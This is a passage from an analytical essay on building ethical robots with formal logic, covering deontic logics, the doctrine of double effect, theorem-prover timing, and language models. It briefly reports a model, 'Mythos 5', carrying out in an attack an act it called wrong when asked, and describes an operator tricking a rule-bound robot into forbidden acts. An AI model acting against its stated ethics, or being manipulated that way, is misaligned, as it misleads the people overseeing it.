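The second difficulty is that richer logics usually make proofs harder to find. A code like Asimov's needs quantifiers ("for every robot", "for every human"). In logics that allow full use of quantifiers, no program can always determine whether a formula follows from the premises, and the search may never end if there is no proof.

The hospital example avoids this problem because Murakami's procedure for Horty's logic always reaches an answer, though it may take a long time. Lyon and van Berkel note that deciding formulas about the choices of several agents, even without obligations, is NEXPTIME-complete, which roughly means that the worst-case time grows at least exponentially with the length of the formula. They concede that logical methods "might not be optimal for real-time reasoning".

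Bringsjord and colleagues replied that ethical codes are small. They estimated that the code, the general truths and the facts about the workplace would total no more than four million formulas, and they thought computers could already reason over that many fast enough. Their evidence was *Project Halo* by Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004). According to *Project Halo Update*, AI experts in that project represented 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus so that computers could answer questions from it.

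This is weak support for a robot in intensive care, because a patient's blood pressure, unlike a chemistry question, changes while the computer works. The number of formulas is also a poor guide to difficulty. A prover may easily handle a million facts about which patient is in which bed, but a few formulas with nested quantifiers can keep it running indefinitely.

In his 2006 slides, Bringsjord explained that human help was needed because "machines are such dim reasoners". That is no longer true, and machines have become far better at proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents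 then reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long.

These agents had advantages that a care robot would lack. They knew that the theorem was true, and the September proof followed a 1995 exposition of the known argument, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains. The 1,000 agents also started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas already proved. A robot does not know in advance whether its planned action is permissible, so it may be searching for a proof that does not exist. The axioms of mathematics also stay fixed during the work, whereas a proof based on a patient's last blood test may be useless after the next one. A patient in pain also could not reasonably be left to wait 28.7 hours for a proof.

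Most of what a care robot has to prove is far easier than Fermat's Last Theorem, as Hyper's time of 0.05 seconds suggests. Engineers could also prove in advance that any dose within certain limits is permissible for any patient whose readings fall within certain ranges, so that the robot only has to check the readings. Better provers make this much more practical than it was in 2006. Proving things in advance works for situations the engineers foresee, but the robot needs a new proof on the spot when circumstances combine in an unforeseen way, which is the situation Bringsjord fears most for a rule-bound robot.

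### Where nobody can state a code

The third difficulty is that the method cannot regulate every robot in every environment. Bringsjord and colleagues thought this demand unfair, since they could only be expected to regulate behaviour that is open to ethical analysis. They wrote that the approach is "impotent" where people cannot formulate an ethical code. They strongly advised against building robots for life-or-death situations unless the relevant ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles clearly in English or another natural language.

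Only people can follow this advice. A robot with an empty code could not prove any significant action permissible, so it would keep stopping to ask for instructions. That would be safe in many settings but useless, and an impatient owner might remove the proof requirement.

The advice is also less demanding than the method. The paper's example of a rule for war is that robots must not harm non-combatants, except perhaps in certain very special cases. That is clear English, but a prover cannot apply it until someone specifies the special cases.

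## Whether ethics and the world can be put into logic

To specify when a robot may harm non-combatants, a logician needs symbols for whatever distinguishes one case from another, which is often a state of mind. Suppose one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that ten civilians nearby will die, and another bombs ten civilians to spread terror. Many people judge the second pilot more harshly, although the same number of civilians die. A logic with symbols only for obligation and action cannot express the difference in the pilots' intentions.

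### Adding minds and time

Bringsjord's later logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), has symbols for what agents know, believe, want and intend. Its core is the event calculus, an older system for reasoning about time, which records what happens and which conditions each event starts or ends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describe the operators that DCEC adds to this core, including these four:

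| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **K**(a, t, φ) | Agent a knows at time t that φ. |
| **B**(a, t, φ) | Agent a believes at time t that φ. |
| **I**(a, t, φ) | Agent a intends at time t that φ. |
| **O**(a, t, φ, χ) | In circumstances φ, agent a ought at time t to see to it that χ, where χ says that some action happens or does not happen. |

The obligation operator includes the agent and the circumstances, so a formula can specify which of two robots must give a dose, and Chisholm's paradox no longer produces a contradiction.

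Knowledge needs its own operator because treating it with ordinary logic can lead to contradictions. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic lets us swap two names for the same person anywhere, so we could contradict this by deriving that the detective does know. The laboratory's theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this problem by temporarily replacing each statement about a mind with a single letter. An ordinary prover then works on the rest and cannot make swaps inside those statements.

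DCEC idealizes its agents by assuming that they know everything that follows from what they know. A nurse who knew the hospital's drug rules and a patient's chart would count as knowing every dangerous combination implied by the two. A robot that relied on this assumption to predict what the nurse would notice could fail to give a necessary warning.

### When an act with a bad effect is allowed

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used DCEC to formalize the doctrine of double effect, a principle that philosophers have long used to justify self-defence and some killing in war. The doctrine allows an act with a foreseen bad effect under certain conditions. The table simplifies the formulas slightly. In it, Γ stands for the premises, σ for the situation, α for the action, μ for utility, g for a good effect, b for a bad one, and ▷ for "is a means to".

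| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden. | Γ ⊬ **O**(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
| F2 | Its net utility, up to some time H, is above a threshold γ. | Γ ⊢ Σμ(effects started) − Σμ(effects ended) > γ |
| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect. | Γ ⊢ **I**(a, t, g) for some g |
| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect. | Γ ⊬ **I**(a, t, b) for every b |
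| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one. | Γ ⊢ ¬(b ▷ g) for every b and g |
| F5 | The agent would rather not have to do it. | Not formalized |

The published formula for F1 has an extra ¬ before the **O**, which would reverse its meaning, so the table follows the wording instead.

To test whether one effect is a means to another, the program deletes every premise that mentions the people or things involved in the first effect. If the second effect then no longer occurs, the first was a means to it.

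Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing the third person in front of it. If we delete the third person, the switch in the first case still saves the two, so the death is a side effect and the doctrine allows the switch. In the second case, the same deletion leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so the death is a means and the doctrine forbids the push. People's choices in experiments fit the same pattern.

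Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran both cases on a computer, with fewer than forty premises each. The cases are two of the nineteen trolley problems in a psychological study they drew on. A death had a utility of −1, and the threshold was 0.5. Simulating the trolley took about a second, and ShadowProver checked F1, F3a and F3b for both cases in 0.57 seconds. Checking F4, the only condition on which the cases differ, took half a second for the switch and less for the push. They supplied the duty to save the two people as a premise, and a rule of DCEC turned that duty into an intention. They left out F5 because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to automate. The system also could not handle uncertainty.

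The test for means works for trolley problems but would fail for some medical treatments. Suppose a drug makes a patient sick today and cures her infection next week. The sickness is only a side effect. But if the program deletes every premise that mentions the patient, it can no longer derive the cure, so it counts the sickness as a means to the cure and the doctrine forbids the drug. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition is "far from perfect" and becomes unintuitive when two effects involve the same object. This is usually the case in medicine, where the patient who suffers the side effects also gets the benefit.

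F1 is also laxer than the 2006 rule, which requires a robot to prove an action permissible before doing it. F1 requires only that no proof of a prohibition exists, so it allows an action that the code doesn't mention. And a prover that has found no such proof may not have searched long enough.

The doctrine also requires access to the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. One has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other satisfies the doctrine, even though both act the same way. They write that this kind of verification is impossible if the system is a black box. Engineers could have the system report its intentions, but they would have to trust the reports.

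### A perfect reasoner with the wrong facts

Gordon Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that even a flawless ethical reasoner can act wrongly if it starts from wrong facts. He imagines a robot whose only moral rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The operator wants a red tower knocked down, but it belongs to someone who is away.

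When the robot refuses a direct order, the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. It knocks the tower down because it has no rule about what happens when it drives into cans. The designers add that rule. The operator then says that the robot's sensor is broken and the tower is really green, and the robot accepts this. The designers make the robot rely on its own sensors over the operator's word. The operator then says that the owner has given him the tower, which no sensor can check, and the robot knocks it down again.

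Finally, the designers make the robot disbelieve everything the operator says after an unethical order. This defeats the trickster but makes the robot useless to an honest operator who forgot which tower was which, because the robot no longer accepts his explanation.

Briggs draws two lessons. First, a robot must work out which consequences of its movements matter morally, without having to consider the countless ones that do not. Second, it must infer what people believe and intend, or it cannot distinguish a liar from someone who is mistaken. DCEC helps a little with the second task because it can represent the operator's belief that the tower is his, but the robot still has to find out whether he believes it.

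Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, tackle part of this problem, which is what a machine should conclude when its sources disagree. In their example, a NATO squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital that terrorists may be using. An "adjudicator" program applies the doctrine of double effect. Its verdict depends on whether the benefit of destroying the building outweighs the harm, and it receives four reports:

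| Source | Report | Does the benefit outweigh the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | Nobody is inside. | No |
| Low-altitude drone, with a software bug | Someone is both inside and not inside. | No verdict |
| Soldier with wall-penetrating radar | Two people are inside, assembling a weapon. | Yes |
| Low-altitude drone, repaired | The two people are civilians, and the "weapon" is a car engine. | No |

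The adjudicator rates its confidence in a claim on four levels. The lowest means that at least one source believes the claim, and the highest means that they all do. After the last report, it concludes with third-level confidence that the benefit does not outweigh the harm, so it does not approve the attack.

The adjudicator reaches the right verdict for a poor reason. Bringsjord and colleagues say that it weighs the arguments behind the reports, and they rely on this to escape Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of combining people's preferences by vote. But in the example, one claim beats another if more sources believe it. The high-altitude drone supplies one of the two votes against the attack, and its report was wrong, because there were people inside. Without that report, the vote would be tied at one to one, which would still have protected the civilians because the doctrine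 requires a proof that the benefit is large enough. But if sources are simply counted, two drones with the same fault would also count as two independent sources.

The program ran, taking about three or four seconds per report, but without a drone or radar. People wrote the reports as formulas. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that they took liberties in assuming good perception, which they describe as outside their expertise, and hope that others will supply it. They also write that human-level perception in robots is close to science fiction, and that this is largely why people should not yet take the threat of killer robots too seriously. This reassurance is odd, because Bringsjord also warns that rule-bound robots could kill us all, and an armed robot that mistakes a car engine for a weapon is dangerous because it perceives badly.

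Nor does adjudication solve Briggs's problem. When the operator lies about owning the red tower, there is no second report to contradict him.

### Who writes the code

Lawyers say that rules have an "open texture" because cases keep turning up that their wording does not settle. Foresight Institute's *Robo-ethics paper and Open-Texture Risk* illustrates this with two men at a lunch counter. The first leaves a dime as a tip. The second puts a finger on the dime, slides it over to his own place, and leaves. We are sure that the second man stole something, even though the waitress still gets the dime, he never picked it up, and he had no legal duty to tip.

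Someone could add a rule against passing off another person's gift as one's own. But the next odd case will need another rule, and nobody can write rules for cases nobody has thought of. The post concludes that common sense has to fill the gaps between formal rules, and that giving a machine common sense is the hard problem of AI.

A formal ethical rule can easily forbid harmless acts, as an example from Bringsjord's own work shows. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose guns with an ethical reasoner that can lock them. The program needed a formal account of why murder is wrong in order to prove that it is, and they chose the idea that killing people cuts them off from all their future goals. The rule they describe forbids preventing another human from achieving their goals, unless the doctrine of double effect makes an exception.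 In simulation, the program proved in under a second that it must lock an attacker's gun, and in about three seconds that it must not lock the gun of an officer who shoots the attacker to save four others. Taken literally, though, the rule also forbids winning a game of chess. The exception hardly applies there, because the winner intends the opponent's defeat.

People also disagree about which code is right, and the 2006 method leaves the choice to them. Bringsjord and colleagues placed their work in the spirit of Leibniz, who dreamed that two philosophers in a dispute would one day say "Let us calculate." Bringsjord has since claimed that his family of logics, which includes DCEC, fulfils Leibniz's dream of a universal language for reasoning. But Leibniz hoped that calculation would settle such disputes, and Bringsjord's method starts only after people have settled which code to use.

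Restricting the code to a limited domain helps with both problems. A hospital that wants a robot to give injections needs rules for its own procedures that its staff and patients can accept, not a theory of theft or agreement among philosophers. This works as long as the robot's job stays narrow. A care robot that lives with a patient will encounter tips, gifts, white lies and family quarrels, and its owners cannot write a code for all of them in advance. Some writers would forbid machines to act wherever people disagree about what is right. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) object that this would give up the machines' benefits, such as the potential of self-driving cars to prevent accidents.

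### Learning the facts, reasoning about the duties

A program that learns from examples does not need a definition of theft, so it may handle borderline cases better. But it learns what people do or say, which may be wrong. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from Twitter users. Some sent it racist messages, it replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, treat this as an instance of the old philosophical mistake of inferring what people ought to do from what they do. Choosing better examples doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to judge which examples are better.

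Kim and colleagues propose a division of labour in which principles come from ethical theory and facts come from data. One of their principles, adapted from Kant, is that people must be able to believe that their reasons for an action would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. For an agent *a* with reasons C and action A, they write this as:

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

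Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that", and ⇒ₓ means that x takes the reasons to justify the action. Suppose I steal a watch from an open display because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches, and I could no longer get away with it. The formula is false, so the theft is wrong.

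We need data to tell whether such a formula is true. For example, an ambulance driver might use the siren on every trip, emergency or not, to arrive sooner. The principle requires that sirens would still speed up ambulances if all drivers did this. That depends on how motorists behave, which a learning system could help to predict, but the system's data can't settle whether the principle is correct.

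This proposal suits Bringsjord's method, which needs facts as premises and has no good source for them. In the paper on guns, he and his co-authors write that they would be "thrilled" if someone could combine machine learning with explicit ethical theories that people can inspect and verify.

However, the hybrid inherits some problems from its principles. Kim and colleagues consider a driver who must brake hard to avoid a pedestrian while another car follows closely behind. They hold that braking respects the autonomy of the driver behind because a rear-end collision, even if probable, is not certain. They conclude that the driver should brake, without checking the other principles. Braking may well be right, but a test that gives no weight to a probable injury is a poor guide for a machine that must act mostly on probabilities. They also use logical notation without defining a system of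 proof, so their method cannot yet provide the guarantee that Bringsjord wants.

A robot could also get its facts by simulation. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) present this as an alternative to logic in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, partly because they doubt that people think by manipulating abstract symbols. Their robot predicts the result of each possible action and scores it. In four experiments, it kept a second robot, standing in for a human, out of danger. But the designers still had to decide what counted as desirable, and for the demonstration they used Asimov's laws. The robot could just as well pass its predictions to a theorem prover as premises.

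### Machines that read English

Language models have removed one of the reasons given in 2006 for translating ethical codes into logic, because a hospital could now give a robot its ethical code in plain English. A language model would probably recognize that the man with the dime did something wrong, although no rule covers the case. This makes the unclear boundaries of moral words less of an obstacle to building ethical machines, but it also weakens the case for using logic.

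Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document of this kind, *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026. It replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic evidently shares Bringsjord's distrust of rules without reasons. But a model trained on good reasons may still not act on them. In the replayed attack, Mythos 5 carried out an act that it called wrong when asked.

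Tests that examine only what a model writes can therefore miss the danger. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) audit the ethical reasoning of language models on five dimensions, including consistency and depth of explanation. Mythos 5 might have scored well on the answers it gave when asked.

Bringsjord is sceptical that large language models reason at all. He put the word "reasoning" in quotation marks in the title of his slides for an October 2023 event held by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord 2023, *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive “Reasoning” from LLMs*). Konstantine Arkoudas, his co-author on the 2006 paper, has since worked with Batzoglou to test 24 models on writing, checking and repairing formal proofs (Arkoudas and Batzoglou 2026, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs with Proofs Under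 Minimal Formalism*). Many of the proofs were in NDL, a simple proof language that Arkoudas invented and the 2006 paper used. The leading models did well on several of the basic tasks, but none solved the hardest. Models often planned a proof well but made mistakes in carrying it out. They also wrote steps that they rejected as invalid when shown them in isolation.

Such mistakes matter less because a simple program can check a proof line by line. A language model could generate a proof that an action is permissible, and the robot would act only if the checker accepted it. The model would not have to be reliable or honest for this task, since the checker would reject any invalid step.

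No program can check the translation from English in the same way. Suppose a model turns "do not harm patients" into a formula that covers only physical injury. Every proof that follows may be valid, but the robot may still humiliate a patient. People can catch this kind of mistake in the code by reading the formulas carefully before the robot starts work, but they cannot check the facts beforehand, because the robot will add new ones every minute it is on the ward.
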